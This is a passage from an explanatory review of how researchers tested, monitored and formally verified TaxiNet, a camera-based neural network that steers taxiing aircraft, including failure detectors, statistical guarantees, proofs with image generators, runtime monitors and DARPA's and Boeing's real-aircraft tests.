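The other repair leaves the steering network unchanged and adds a second network that flags a camera image if the aircraft is likely to leave the runway from where the image was taken. Gupta and colleagues built the first version from 12 grid-based tubes, covering three runways, two times of day and two cloud conditions. The 2024 version uses learned tubes instead.

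The team used the tube to label the training images automatically. The computer picks a random state, renders the image and marks it as dangerous if the state lies inside the tube. The team produced 240,000 images this way, covering mornings and nights at Grant County, Atlanta and Eielson. It then tested the detector in the evening, a time of day not included in the training images, on those three runways and on two new ones at Newark and San Francisco.

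These labels are more useful than the size of the network's error. From some states, the network badly misjudged the aircraft's position but later estimates corrected its course, while from others a small error grew until the aircraft left the runway. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal also trained five copies of TaxiNet and treated disagreement among them as a warning, but the copies agreed on wrong answers in some dangerous states and disagreed in some harmless ones.

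The detector scores each image from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to lead to failure. The team set the alarm threshold with a method called conformal prediction, using dangerous images that the detector had not trained on. They chose the threshold so that the detector would flag 99.5% of these images. The resulting threshold was 0.019, so the detector raises an alarm even when an image's score indicates that it is very probably safe.

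The results show the downside of this caution. Recall is the share of dangerous images that the detector flags, and accuracy is the share of all images it classifies correctly.

| Alarm threshold | Average recall | Average accuracy | Accuracy in San Francisco (clear / overcast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, without calibration | 98.0% | 94.3% | 84.8% / 82.1% |
| 0.019, calibrated on the training conditions | 99.2% | 89.8% | 72.3% / 70.1% |
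| Recalibrated with images from the test conditions | 99.5% | 87.3% | 67.0% / 64.8% |

The mathematical guarantee of 99.5% recall holds only for images from the same mixture of conditions as the calibration images. Average recall fell slightly below 99.5% in the evening and on new runways, but reached it once the team added images from those conditions. An operator could not add such images before the first visit to an unfamiliar airport.

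With the threshold of 0.019, the detector caught 99.9% of the dangerous images at San Francisco, but it raised false alarms on almost 30% of all images there.

Some of what the detector learned makes sense to a person. It flagged images taken close to the runway edge and images with markings that TaxiNet confused with the centerline. It also classified one scene as dangerous by day but safe at night, because lights along the centerline then helped TaxiNet find its position. It did less well on a test runway with yellow lines, which misled TaxiNet but were absent from the training runways. Many of its other mistakes were at the boundary of the tube, where two almost identical images can have different labels.

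### What the aircraft does after a warning

A detector makes the aircraft safer only if the system can respond. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal tried two responses.

In one experiment, the controller switched to a simulated GPS whose position errors were typically about a metre. This shrank the tube considerably, though the paper gives no figure. The improvement is unsurprising, since GPS replaced a poor position estimate with a good one. Switching doesn't help when GPS is unavailable.

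In the other, the aircraft slowed by 0.01 m/s for each flagged image and returned to normal control after a safe one. This shrank the tube by 42%, from 25.75% to 14.83% of the state space. With the detector running, the system processed 25 images per second instead of 33, which is still fast enough for taxiing.

If every image raised an alarm at that rate, the aircraft would slow by 0.25 m/s each second and take 20 seconds to stop. The team computed its tubes for 10 seconds, after which the aircraft would still be moving at half its original speed. Some starts may have dropped out of the tube only because the slower aircraft had not yet reached the edge.

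The study's simplified aircraft model may also overstate the 42% benefit of slowing down. In its equations, the turning rate does not depend on speed, so a slower aircraft turns in a tighter curve. A real aircraft steered by its nose wheel follows roughly the same curve at any taxiing speed for a given wheel angle. Slowing down would still give the system more images per metre and therefore more chances to correct itself.

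On the published figures, the detector with slowing did about twice as well as retraining, but this comparison is rough because the study did not test the two under matching conditions. Retraining adds no work during operation and causes no false alarms, but it requires access to the network, its original training images and a simulator. The detector can protect a system whose steering network nobody can change, but building it still requires a simulator, and its false alarms would slow the aircraft unnecessarily.

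An engineer could use both retraining and the detector, but would do better to retrain the steering network first. Each label in the detector's training set depends on what that network does with an image. Retraining the network later would change the tube, so the detector would need new labels and further training. Unlike the monitors of Collins Aerospace, the detector relies on the same camera as the steering network, so a dirty lens could impair both at once.

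### Changing the steering law instead

Changing the steering law can also reduce the harm from wrong estimates. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) measured a taxiing network's errors on a set of test images. They then asked what would happen if the network made the most harmful error within a given bound at every moment.

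The analysis covered 20 seconds of taxiing, with the aircraft starting on the centerline and pointing straight ahead. With the original steering law, the aircraft was certain to stay on the runway if the error bound covered up to 99.68% of the errors in the test set. With a bound that covered 99.7%, the worst sequence of errors could drive the aircraft off the runway. Other settings of the same law still kept it on the runway at 99.7%.

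The formula for the steering angle shows why the settings matter. Suppose the position estimate is wrong by a constant e metres and the heading estimate by a constant h degrees, both in the same direction. The aircraft settles where the steering angle is zero:

distance from the line = e + (0.44 ÷ 0.74) × h ≈ e + 0.6h

A constant heading error of 5 degrees therefore puts the aircraft 3 m off the line, even if the position estimate is perfect. Responding more strongly to heading makes this worse. Lin and colleagues found that a control law that did so let the aircraft drift off the runway while it was aligned according to the estimates. When the law responded too strongly to position, the aircraft overcorrected and swung past the edge.

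A better steering law adds no overhead in operation and needs no new images, but it can't correct the estimates. The safety result covers only one starting state and errors within the bound. About three in a thousand test images had larger errors. If those errors cluster at one place, such as a misleading marking, the aircraft could meet many in a row.

### From runways to taxiways

The single straight runway has become a fairly easy test for failure-finding methods. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) used the taxiing task only to check how faithfully their model reproduced camera images. They tested their verification procedure on emergency braking, which they describe as the benchmark that remains open.

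Taxiways are harder because they have curves, junctions and several possible routes. *Filtering Framework for Aircraft Localization During Taxiing Using Semantic Segmentation* (Prince, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that uses a wing camera to find the aircraft's position on an airport map but does not steer. One part marks pavement, taxiway centerlines and hold-short lines in each image, and another compares the result with what the camera should see from various positions on the map. Other sensors supply the heading and speed.

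In 60 simulated daytime runs at Ohio University Airport, the median sideways error was 7 cm and the median error along the taxiway was 1.95 m. In nine runs, the final position was wrong by 10 m or more. These failures occurred mostly on long straight stretches where no centerline or hold-short line was in view. The scene there looks nearly the same from many positions, so the images could not correct the error that had built up from the speed measurements.

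The map gives this system information that TaxiNet lacks, and junctions, which caused TaxiNet a lot of trouble, help it estimate its position. But it also depends on visible paint. Prince and colleagues show one failed run in which the system estimated the aircraft's position incorrectly and reported too little uncertainty, so a safety monitor relying on that uncertainty could have missed the error.

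## Estimating and proving how often the system fails

Every failure rate from simulation depends on how the tester chose the test conditions. If p(x) is the probability that the test program picks conditions x, then

failure rate = Σ p(x) × fail(x)

Here fail(x) is 1 if the run from x breaks the requirement and 0 otherwise, and the sum covers all possible conditions. The sum depends on the system, through fail(x), and also on the p(x) that the tester chooses. The original TaxiNet failed in 45% of the runs that Fremont and colleagues drew from their test program. If they had started every run just before the runway crossing, the same network would have failed in most of them.

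### Reweighting runs from a failure search

A search that concentrates on failures draws its tests from a different distribution, q(x), so the share of failures it finds is too high. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each run a weight:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) × fail(xᵢ), with w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

If the search picks some conditions eight times as often as the original program would, each failure under those conditions counts as one eighth of a failure. The weights below come from the distribution of start positions that VerifAI learned for the generic network. The failure rates in the last column are invented, but they average 18% over the original distribution, which matches the generic network's failure rate.

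| Start position | Original probability p | Learned probability q | Weight p/q | Invented failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400–1,600 m | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 50% |
| 1,200–1,400 m | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 30% |
| 0–200 m | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2 | 30% |
| Everywhere else | 0.70 | about 0.01 | about 70 | 10% |

With these rates, nearly half the runs from the learned distribution would fail. Weighting the runs brings the average estimate back to 18%, but any single estimate could be far off. Of 1,000 runs, only about ten would start in the last row, and each failure among them would add 70/1,000, or 7 percentage points, to the estimate. On average, one of those ten would fail. If none did, which would happen about a third of the time, the estimate would be about 11%, and if two did, it would be about 25%.

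The estimate from the learned distribution has a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for 1,000 ordinary random runs. Matching that precision would take about 34,000 runs from the learned distribution.

The real weights could vary even more. Cross-entropy sampling also shifts the probabilities for the time of day, the weather and the other parameters, and a run's weight is the product of the ratios for all the parameters. Six ratios of 2, for example, give a weight of 64. The probabilities also change during the search, so each run's weight must be calculated from the probabilities the sampler used to draw it.

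Importance sampling works much better when failures are rare and the search has found nearly all the places where they occur. Suppose the aircraft left the runway only from starts between 1,400 and 1,600 m, in 5% of those runs, or 0.5% of all runs. The learned distribution would then need about one eighth as many runs as random sampling for the same precision. A tester cannot know in advance that the other starts are safe, but can limit the loss of precision if they are not by drawing half the tests from the original program. This keeps every weight at or below 2 and, in the table's example, shrinks the margin to 2.6 points.

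Fremont and colleagues did not reweight any runs; they took their failure rates from separate random tests.

### How many runs a statistical guarantee needs

The *SAVER* toolbox calculates how many random runs a tester needs for a chosen precision and confidence. It treats the system as a black box, so the calculation is the same for any network. One of its two methods uses the formula

n ≥ ln(2/β) / (2ε²)

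where ε is the largest acceptable error in the estimated probability and β is the chance that the error is larger. For the taxiing test, the team chose ε = 0.1 and β = 0.001, which gives 381 runs. These took two hours.

With noise added to the small network's images, the aircraft came within 1 m of the centerline in fewer than the required 90% of runs. The team had to widen the limit to 1.9 m to include 90% of runs.

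With ε = 0.1, however, the true probability could be 10 points lower than the observed share. The 381 runs therefore guarantee only that the aircraft ends within 1.9 m with a probability of at least 80%. They could rule out a true probability of 90% for ending within 1 m only if the aircraft did so in fewer than 80% of runs, and *SAVER* does not report that share.

The toolbox's other method needs 126 runs and uses the worst result, 2.25 m, as the limit. This supports the full claim that, with 99.9% confidence, at least 90% of such runs end within 2.25 m. Reducing ε to one percentage point in the first method would take 38,005 runs, or more than eight days of simulation at the same speed.

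Both guarantees apply only to simulated runs from one starting state with that kind of noise. The noise changes each pixel independently, but a shadow changes many neighbouring pixels together and can stay in view for many seconds.

### Testing near the edge of the safe region

*Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis* (He, Yu and colleagues) uses a NASA tool called SYSAI to map the conditions under which a centerline-tracking system works. SYSAI fits a statistical model to completed runs and uses it to predict how far the aircraft will stray under untested conditions. It then runs new tests near the predicted boundary between safe and unsafe conditions and updates the model. This locates the boundary with few runs. As with cross-entropy sampling, however, the share of failures among those runs is not a failure rate, because the method deliberately tests some conditions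 more than others.

The team, from NASA and Boeing, trained the network on simulated images from 9 am. In nominal runs in clear weather, the success rate was high from about 9 am to 1 pm and fell sharply afterwards, when the wing cast a shadow on the runway. The limit on deviation was 40 feet (12 m), so the aircraft strayed much further in failed runs than Boeing's 1.5 m requirement allows. The team attributes the drop to the shadow but does not describe a test without it. The result agrees with the 2020 study and suggests that the network failed in scenes missing from its training images.

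The success rate was also lower before 9 am, which He and colleagues attribute to darker images. In a separate experiment, they changed the camera's brightness and contrast while keeping the aircraft's start the same. Bad settings made the aircraft veer off the runway, mostly to the left, so image quality alone can cause failures. The 2020 study did not test this. But the clearest problem was overexposure, so the experiment only weakly supports the claim that dim light caused the early-morning failures.

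SYSAI also tested the effect of a dirty lens, which the 2020 test program did not cover, using a black square 10 pixels wide placed at different points in the image. In most positions the square had little effect, but near the horizon or the aircraft's front wheel it could cause large deviations. An engineer could use these results to decide which part of a lens most needs to stay clean.

All these maps are predictions from simulated runs and do not guarantee how the system behaves in conditions between the tested points. A real insect or raindrop may also blur or distort the image in ways that a black square does not.

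### Rules based on the network's neurons

In *Case Study*, Kadron, Gopinath and colleagues (2021) looked inside Boeing's 24-layer network for signs that an estimate was correct, rather than running the aircraft. They used Prophecy, a tool that records which neurons are on or off for each image and learns rules from these patterns. According to one rule, if five particular neurons are off, the position estimate is within 1 m of the truth. This rule held for all 1,792 images in the dataset for which those neurons were off.

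The rules also help explain the network's behaviour. For images matching this rule, the pixels that most affected the five neurons lay between the aircraft's nose and the centerline, where a person would look to judge the distance. For a rule that predicted errors, the highlighted pixels in one sequence included a blue line, which probably interfered with the estimate.

Kadron and colleagues used 13,885 images to find 396 rules that predict correct estimates and 418 that predict errors. On 2,777 new images, the best rules for correct estimates were very precise, and the best rules for errors were right more than 70% of the time. They could not prove any of the rules for all possible images because the available proof tools could not handle the network's convolutions and activation function.

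They therefore switched to the small network. For each sequence of similar images, they took the lowest and highest value of each pixel. They then used the proof tool Marabou to check every possible image that fell within those ranges and matched the rule. For 33 of 111 sequences, they proved that the estimated position always stayed within 10 m of the centerline.

This guarantee limits the network's estimate but not the aircraft's actual position, and a network that always returned zero would satisfy it. Kadron and colleagues could not prove that the estimates were correct because nobody knows the true position for every image within the pixel ranges. The code of Boeing's larger network already keeps its outputs within the runway limits, so that network would pass the same check however wrong its estimates were.

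### From image errors to a failure probability

A table of how often the network makes each kind of error can be turned into a failure probability for the whole taxiing system. In their closed-loop case study, Păsăreanu and colleagues did this for the 24-layer network using 11,108 images supplied by Boeing. They divided position into five bands and heading into three and counted how often the network confused them. For heading, the results were:

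| True heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

These percentages replace the camera and the network in a simplified model of the system, a Markov chain. At each step, the model picks an estimate at random, using the percentages for the aircraft's true state. The controller then steers left, right or straight ahead, and the aircraft moves to its next state. The program PRISM adds up the probabilities of all paths that take the aircraft more than 8 m from the line or more than 35 degrees off course.

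According to the published percentages, an aircraft on the line and pointing straight ahead continues straight 61% of the time, turns right 27% of the time and turns left 12% of the time. In this coarse model, two right turns in a row break the heading limit. After a wrong right turn, the network usually detects that the aircraft is off course, and the chance of another right turn is only about 4%. Multiplying 27% by 4% gives a probability of about 1% that the aircraft breaks the limit within two steering decisions.

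That result depends on the network making an independent estimate at each step. If a shadow or a confusing marking made it repeat its first estimate, every wrong first turn would lead to a second one in the same direction, and the probability would be 39% instead of 1%. Real errors probably fall between these extremes, but we cannot tell where from the table of errors because it treats each image separately.

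Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a run-time guard based on Prophecy's rules. The guard rejects any image that matches an error pattern and takes another, and it stops the aircraft after ten rejections in a row. About 82% of the images passed, and 76% of the heading estimates from those images were correct, compared with 70% without the guard. The guard also lowered the calculated failure probabilities.

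If each image had an independent 18% chance of rejection, ten rejections in a row would occur about three times in 100 million. But ten images taken from nearly the same place are likely to look alike, so the guard could stop the aircraft much more often at a difficult spot.

PRISM's calculation is exact for the model, but the percentages come from a limited set of images. The team calculated confidence intervals to account for this, but only for the first four steps because calculating more took too long. The intervals are also valid only if the images are representative and conditions do not change. A new airport or different weather would require a new table.

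### Which estimates keep the aircraft safe

It is also possible to work out what the network must get right without making any assumption about its accuracy. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, removed the camera and the network from the model and proceeded as follows:

1. They checked that the controller keeps the aircraft safe when every estimate is correct.
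2. They allowed the estimates to take any value, however wrong.
3. A program worked backwards from the unsafe states to find the sequences of estimates that could lead to them.
4. The program excluded those sequences and kept all the others.

The remaining sequences form the weakest assumption, meaning it rules out no more than safety requires. Any network that satisfies it keeps the modelled aircraft within the case study's position and heading limits.

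The assumption allows some large errors. For example, when the aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 m to the right of the centerline and pointing more than about 12 degrees to the right, the assumption still holds if the network wrongly places it near the centerline but recognises that it is pointing right. The controller turns left in either case. Boeing has used such conditions to help define its requirements for the network.

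The team considered it infeasible to prove that the real network always satisfies the assumption, so they proposed enforcing it with a monitor that stops the system when a sequence of estimates violates it. In the simplest version, position and heading each have three bands and the monitor has seven states. With 101 position bands, the monitor has 301 states and took about 82 seconds to compute on a laptop.

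This monitor uses only the network's estimates, but it can guarantee safety even when they are wrong because, in the model, the aircraft starts from a known position and moves exactly as commanded. Each estimate determines a steering command, and the commands determine where the aircraft goes. The monitor's seven states are the seven safe combinations of position and heading that the modelled aircraft can reach, so the monitor in effect tracks the aircraft's position without any view of the runway.

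On a real aircraft, wind, tire slip or a slightly wrong starting position would gradually make that record inaccurate. Independent position measurements could correct it but would require another sensor. The guarantee covers every possible image, but it depends on a very simple model of the aircraft's motion.

The monitor may also stop the aircraft too often. Using error percentages from the same 11,108 images, Păsăreanu and colleagues found that the probability of a stop approaches 100% as the run gets longer, though it rises much more slowly with a more accurate network. A stopped aircraft counts as safe, so the safety guarantee does not mean that the aircraft will complete its route.

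### Replacing the camera with an image generator

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Sydney Katz and colleagues analysed the small network together with the images it might receive. They trained a second network, the generator, to produce images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two extra numbers. These account for differences between images taken at the same position and heading, such as whether a centerline dash is in view.

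The generator learned from 10,000 simulated images of a 200 m stretch of runway by competing with another network that tried to distinguish its images from the training images. This first generator was too complex for the proof tools, so the team trained a simpler one to imitate it. Another simple generator, trained directly by competition, produced only views between the painted dashes, so a proof based on it would have left out an important part of the runway's appearance.

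Joining the generator to the taxiing network gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels. The team divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a proof tool calculated the lowest and highest steering angles that any image from the generator could cause. The team used these ranges to determine, step by step, which cells the aircraft could reach.

The calculation includes every cell the aircraft could reach, and sometimes cells it could not. A safe result is therefore a proof, but an unsafe result may be a false alarm. Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any sideways position if its heading error is reasonably small. The analysis was inconclusive for aircraft near the edge and pointing outwards, which probably leave the runway. An aircraft that starts with a heading error of up to 10 degrees reaches a small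 region around the centerline within 16 seconds and stays there.

The generator's training images came from a stretch of runway beginning at about 300 m, so the failures that Chakraborty and Bansal later found at 110 m and 190 m on the same runway do not contradict the proof. The proof also does not cover other weather or times of day, which the team left for future work.

Even on the original stretch, the proof applies only to images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues measured how well the generator covered the training images by finding the generated image closest to each one. To calculate the distance between two images, they added up the squared differences over all pixels and took the square root. On this scale, changing one pixel from white to black gives a distance of 1.

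A short distance between two images does not ensure that the taxiing network responds to them in the same way. In the stress tests by Julian and colleagues, changes of at most 0.028 per pixel drove the aircraft off the runway. Over 128 pixels, that is a distance of at most 0.028 × √128, or about 0.32. Those changes were chosen to cause harm, so an ordinary mismatch of the same size would usually do less harm. Still, a short distance alone is not enough to extend the proof to real images.

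The team also excluded extreme values of the generator's two extra inputs after finding in its first verification results that these values often produced unrealistic images. This removed 36% of the possible combinations. Katz and colleagues report that the exclusion had little effect on how well the generator matched the training images, but the final guarantee does not cover the excluded combinations.

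### More realistic image models

Later work has improved the proofs and the image models. In 2025, Cai, Fan and Bak verified the same taxiing system with a method that analyses several steps together. Analysing each step separately can combine a position from one possible run with a heading from another, which makes the reachable region look larger than it is.

Akinwande and colleagues replaced the generator, whose two extra inputs had no direct physical meaning, with a model whose extra inputs represent physical conditions, such as lighting. This lets researchers state which conditions a proof covers. The new model has almost the same number of parameters, but its typical pixel error on unseen taxiing images was 0.0320, about a fifth lower than the earlier generator's 0.0407. The team did not repeat the taxiing proof with the new model.

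Their emergency-braking test gives an idea of how much such proofs can cover with colour images. After 550 hours on a graphics processor, the method had proved 47% of the starting regions safe, found failures in 35%, and not yet analysed most of the rest. Each image contained 3,072 numbers, about a seventieth as many as a full-size TaxiNet image.

The taxiing problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* is narrower than the proof by Katz and colleagues. It uses their combined generator and controller, but requires checking only whether the output stays close to that of a simpler linear model. Proving this could support a later proof about the aircraft's path, but would not by itself show that the aircraft stays on the runway.

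More faithful images make a proof more informative, but Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their model only on simulated images. They have no formal guarantee that its images include everything a real camera might capture, and they propose training it on real camera data next.

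## Tests on a real aircraft and on real images

All the failure rates, reachable tubes and proofs described so far come from simulated images. The main public account of a test on a real aircraft is a news report DARPA published on 29 January 2020, at the end of the first phase of Assured Autonomy. It describes a live exercise with a small test aircraft.

### The live exercise

In the exercise, the assurance software detected an obstacle in the path of the taxiing aircraft and steered the aircraft around it. When the camera feed was noisy or obscured, the software stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue. DARPA says the tools also detected anomalies that could make the learning component misbehave, and that the system stayed safe despite them, but it does not describe the anomalies.

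The exercise showed that the software could recognise a problem on a real vehicle and act on it in time, which a simulation cannot establish. Its reliability is unknown because DARPA does not report how many runs, missed obstacles or false alarms there were. Even if the software had succeeded in ten out of ten trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence.

A blocked camera is also easier to notice than the problems the Berkeley team found in simulation. The afternoon images that confused the original TaxiNet were bright and sharp, and unusual only for the shadow in them. Software that looks for noise or a covered lens could classify them as normal.

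DARPA reports no tracking rate for any network, retrained or not. It also does not say which tools ran on the aircraft and which ran only in Boeing's simulation, or which network steered the aircraft. The retraining paper appeared in May 2020, about four months later. A retrained network may have been on board, but Fremont and colleagues measured the improvement from 55% to 86% in simulation.

The programme's manager, Sandeep Neema, said important work remained before the technologies could be deployed. The second phase was to cover more hazards and make the systems more robust to changes in their surroundings.

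In that phase, Collins Aerospace worked on a different task, keeping a safe distance from other aircraft. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes how Boeing researchers also took a learning-based avoidance system to a full-scale aircraft. Osipychev and Margineantu had worked on the TaxiNet study too, but the new system plans a route around another aircraft instead of tracking a centerline, so its success is no evidence about TaxiNet.

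### How the Collins monitors worked

Three of the Collins monitors estimated the cross-track error without using the neural network, as Cofer describes:

| Monitor | How it estimates the sideways position | When the system relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the movement implied by the GPS velocity | Normally, as the preferred source |
| Computer vision | Finds the centerline with conventional edge and pattern detection | When GPS is unavailable or less accurate |
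| Inertial | Adds up movement calculated from measured accelerations | When the other two are unavailable |

A position estimate calculated by adding up movements drifts over time, because the errors add up too. For example, a constant velocity error of 5 cm per second becomes a position error of 1.5 m after 30 seconds. The vision monitor therefore resets the GPS monitor's position estimate whenever the vision monitor has a good view of the line.

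The position error from an acceleration error grows faster, with the square of the time. An acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² produces a position error of ½ × 0.01 × 10² = 0.5 m after 10 seconds and 4.5 m after 30. The inertial monitor is therefore too inaccurate for a whole run but accurate enough for a short gap. At 5 m/s, an aircraft crosses a 45 m wide runway in nine seconds, so the monitor could estimate its position through an intersection with hidden markings even without GPS.

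A fourth monitor checked whether the camera image resembled the network's training data. The system used this check to let the aircraft recover after a temporary slowdown or halt.

A selector continually chose the monitor with the highest confidence and passed that monitor's estimate to a contingency manager, which decided whether to slow or stop the aircraft. The manager based this decision on both the aircraft's current position and where it would stop if it braked, so the system could slow or stop an aircraft that was still well inside the runway.

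Suppose a runway edge is 10 m from the centerline, and an aircraft 8 m from the centerline points 10 degrees outwards and can brake at 1 m/s². From 5 m/s it needs 12.5 m to stop, during which it moves another 2.2 m sideways and crosses the edge. From 2.5 m/s it needs a quarter of that distance and stops about 8.5 m from the centerline. Slowing down early also gives the network's estimate time to improve and the monitors' uncertainty time to fall, so the aircraft may not have to stop.

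The Collins team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, along with proofs that the software met those specifications. The proofs cover the decision logic but can't guarantee that the position estimates are accurate or that the brakes perform as expected.

The team ran the morning-trained network at 4 pm, and it also ran a network at noon that had been trained only on afternoon images. Cofer reports that the monitors intervened in the noon run too, and that the system slowed or stopped the aircraft because of its predicted cross-track error.

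These runs were probably simulated. Cofer labels them with exact clock times, as one would label a simulator setting, and neither Cofer nor Collins Aerospace mentions a real aircraft for them. Collins describes a learning component with a "simulated defect", but this refers to the faulty network and doesn't show whether the aircraft was simulated too. The runs differ from the events in DARPA's account, where the triggers were an obstacle and a spoiled camera feed.

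Cofer raises the general difficulty that the monitors and backup behaviour in such designs have to be simpler to verify than the network they guard. This seems achievable for taxiing, since GPS and edge detection are well understood. But if the monitors always measured the position accurately, the aircraft could steer by them and would hardly need the network. The design makes most sense when the monitors' estimates are accurate enough to show whether the aircraft is about to leave the runway but too rough or intermittent for smooth steering.

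An aircraft that stops on an active runway, or where two runways cross, gets in the way of others, so the Collins team required the system to minimize unnecessary stops. Cofer gives no figures for how often it stopped unnecessarily.

### A model that doubts the network's estimates

Asaadi and colleagues at SGT use a dynamic Bayesian network, a model that updates probabilities as new observations arrive, to calculate the probability that the aircraft is within 2 m of the centerline. The network divides the width of the runway into nine bands, seven of them within the 2 m limit, and gives each band a probability.

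At each step the model combines several kinds of evidence. The previous position and the network's previous estimates indicate where the controller has probably steered the aircraft. A set of 280 decision trees separately estimates the position from the camera image. When an outlier detector flags the image as unlike familiar images, the model gives the image less weight.

The model also makes predictions for the next two seconds, in six steps of a third of a second each. The team chose this period based on the time an aircraft would need to leave the runway after passing the 2 m limit. If the probability of being outside the limit reaches 30%, the model no longer classifies the taxiing as assured.

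Asaadi and colleagues tested the model in a flight simulator with two versions of the position-estimating network. They compared how often the network's own estimate and the model recognised that the aircraft was really more than 2 m from the line:

| Network's training conditions | Test conditions | Violations shown by the network's estimate | Violations caught by the model | Safe positions the model accepted |
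|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon, clear and overcast | Clear, 7:30 am | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Afternoon, clear and overcast | Clear, 10:15 am | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| Afternoon, clear and overcast | Overcast, 7:30 am | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Morning and afternoon, clear only | Overcast, 12:15 pm | 1% | 99% | 80% |
| Morning and afternoon, clear only | Clear, 11:45 am | 20% | 80% | 98% |

The row for 12:15 pm shows why a system should not judge its safety by the network's output alone. The network had been trained only on clear skies, and under clouds it placed the aircraft within 2 m of the line in 99% of the cases where it was actually farther away. The model detected nearly all of these errors, but it also rejected one in five safe positions.

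The row for 11:45 am is more troubling because the sky was clear, as in training, yet the network revealed only a fifth of the violations, and the model missed a fifth of them. Training and test conditions that fit the same broad description evidently don't guarantee good results.

The team built the model from about 37,000 simulated images with known positions. Its decision trees use the same camera as the network, so they could share some of the network's weaknesses. On a real aircraft, they would need real images with accurate positions for training. Asaadi and colleagues write that they deployed a display of the probability on their industrial partner's system to inform the crew of safety observers, but they publish no measurements from its use there.

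### Monitors learned from simulated failures

Torfah and colleagues learned two warning rules, a third kind of monitor, from simulated runs. One of the rules also takes skid marks into account.

A useful warning has to come before the aircraft is in trouble, so the team labelled each moment of a run by what happened shortly afterwards. The program skipped the next five time steps and examined the ten after those. If the tracking requirement held in at least eight of the ten, the moment counted as safe. The five-step gap gives the backup controller time to take over, and allowing two bad steps means that a brief error the aircraft would correct by itself doesn't make the moment count as unsafe.

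An algorithm then fitted a decision tree, a series of simple questions about the conditions, to these labelled moments. The team penalised missed dangers more heavily than false alarms. A person can read a decision tree and check whether its questions make sense, which is harder with a neural network such as the 2024 failure detector.

The rules use no camera images and none of TaxiNet's estimates. Torfah and colleagues recommend that a monitor rely on information that the aircraft can observe reliably in operation, and a shadow that causes errors in the network's estimates does not affect a clock. The disadvantage is that the rules cannot account for what is on the runway unless another source supplies that information. In the simulator, the program could obtain the position of the skid marks. A real aircraft would need a current map of them or a sensor to find them, and new marks appear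 whenever aircraft land.

The learned hours would not apply directly to a runway with a different direction either. A rule based on the angle between the sun and the aircraft would be more general, and an aircraft can calculate that angle from its position and heading and the date and time.

The published tests were all run in simulation, and Torfah and colleagues state that preparing their monitors to run on a real system was beyond the scope of their tool. They report no rates of false alarms or missed failures, so their monitors cannot be ranked against the Collins or SGT systems.

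### Boeing's automated taxi tests in 2025

In 2025, Boeing tested automated taxiing on a much larger scale than the DARPA exercise, which used a small aircraft. Boeing used a specially equipped single-engine Cessna Caravan on the runway at Moffett Field, next to NASA's Ames Research Center in California.

The tests covered two technologies (Boeing, 2025). "Digital taxi" sends the crew their route as text and maps, whereas air traffic control now gives it by voice. "Auto taxi" uses the route and sensor data to steer the aircraft. Boeing engineers in a trailer converted controllers' instructions into digital form and sent them to the Caravan. The crew accepted each instruction and either taxied by hand or switched on the automatic system.

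NASA reports that the aircraft followed the digital instructions to the runway "without additional pilot inputs". Two pilots were on board to monitor it, and the team simulated the other traffic at a quiet airfield. The demonstration showed that the parts could work together on a full-size aircraft, but it did not test the automatic system at a busy airport.

In June 2025, Boeing was still analysing the data to find out whether everything had worked as designed. Neither Boeing nor NASA gives the number of runs, the distance from the centerline or how often a pilot had to intervene, so the results cannot be compared with those from the TaxiNet simulations.

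The Caravan tests are part of a certification project by Boeing and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which approves aircraft and equipment in Europe, according to Warwick's *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*. The project uses automated taxiing as an example to work out what a regulator should require of safety-related machine learning.

The system in that project has a broader task than TaxiNet, as it is meant to guide an aircraft from the gate to the runway. Boeing describes a machine-learning component that detects and classifies objects and markings, and a control component that operates the nosewheel, thrust and brakes while pilots supervise. In EASA's description, as summarised by Inside Unmanned Systems, the system also receives its clearance by radio, reads it back and plans the route. It finds obstacles with lidar, which measures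 distances with laser pulses, and optional cameras recognise what the obstacles are.

This system and TaxiNet come from the same manufacturer and both handle taxiing, but none of these accounts traces the newer system to TaxiNet. The Caravan tests don't show that Boeing solved TaxiNet's problem with shadows or intersections, because a system with lidar, a map and other sensors might never have had that problem.

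### Real video of taxiing aircraft

Testing a network on recorded real-world images is cheaper than testing it on an aircraft. In *Computer Vision Dataset for Aircraft Taxi Operations*, Horn and Brown assembled more than 33 hours of forward-facing video from NASA research flights with two four-engined aircraft, a DC-8 and a P-3. The video covers 310 ground movements, including take-off and landing rolls. The abstract lists 22 airports, while the results section lists 26.

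The recordings include conditions that the 2020 test program left out. Sixty of the movements took place at night, and the notes on video quality list rain and smudges on the camera. The recordings also cover real surfaces and markings at many airports, while the Berkeley team used a single simulated runway.

Horn and Brown did not test a network on the videos, and using them for TaxiNet would take some preparation. The flight data give latitude, longitude and orientation but not distance from the centerline. A tester could calculate that distance from the GPS position and a runway survey, but a GPS error of a metre or more would be too large for checking a 1.5 m limit. The data and video also match only to within one second, during which an aircraft moving at 5 m/s with a heading error of 5 degrees would move about 0.4 m sideways. Measuring the position of the painted line in the image might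 work better.

TaxiNet's training images also came from a camera on the right wing of another aircraft, so the line would probably appear in a different part of the picture than it did in those images. A tester would have to retrain the network for the new camera, and the result would then apply to the retrained network rather than the original.

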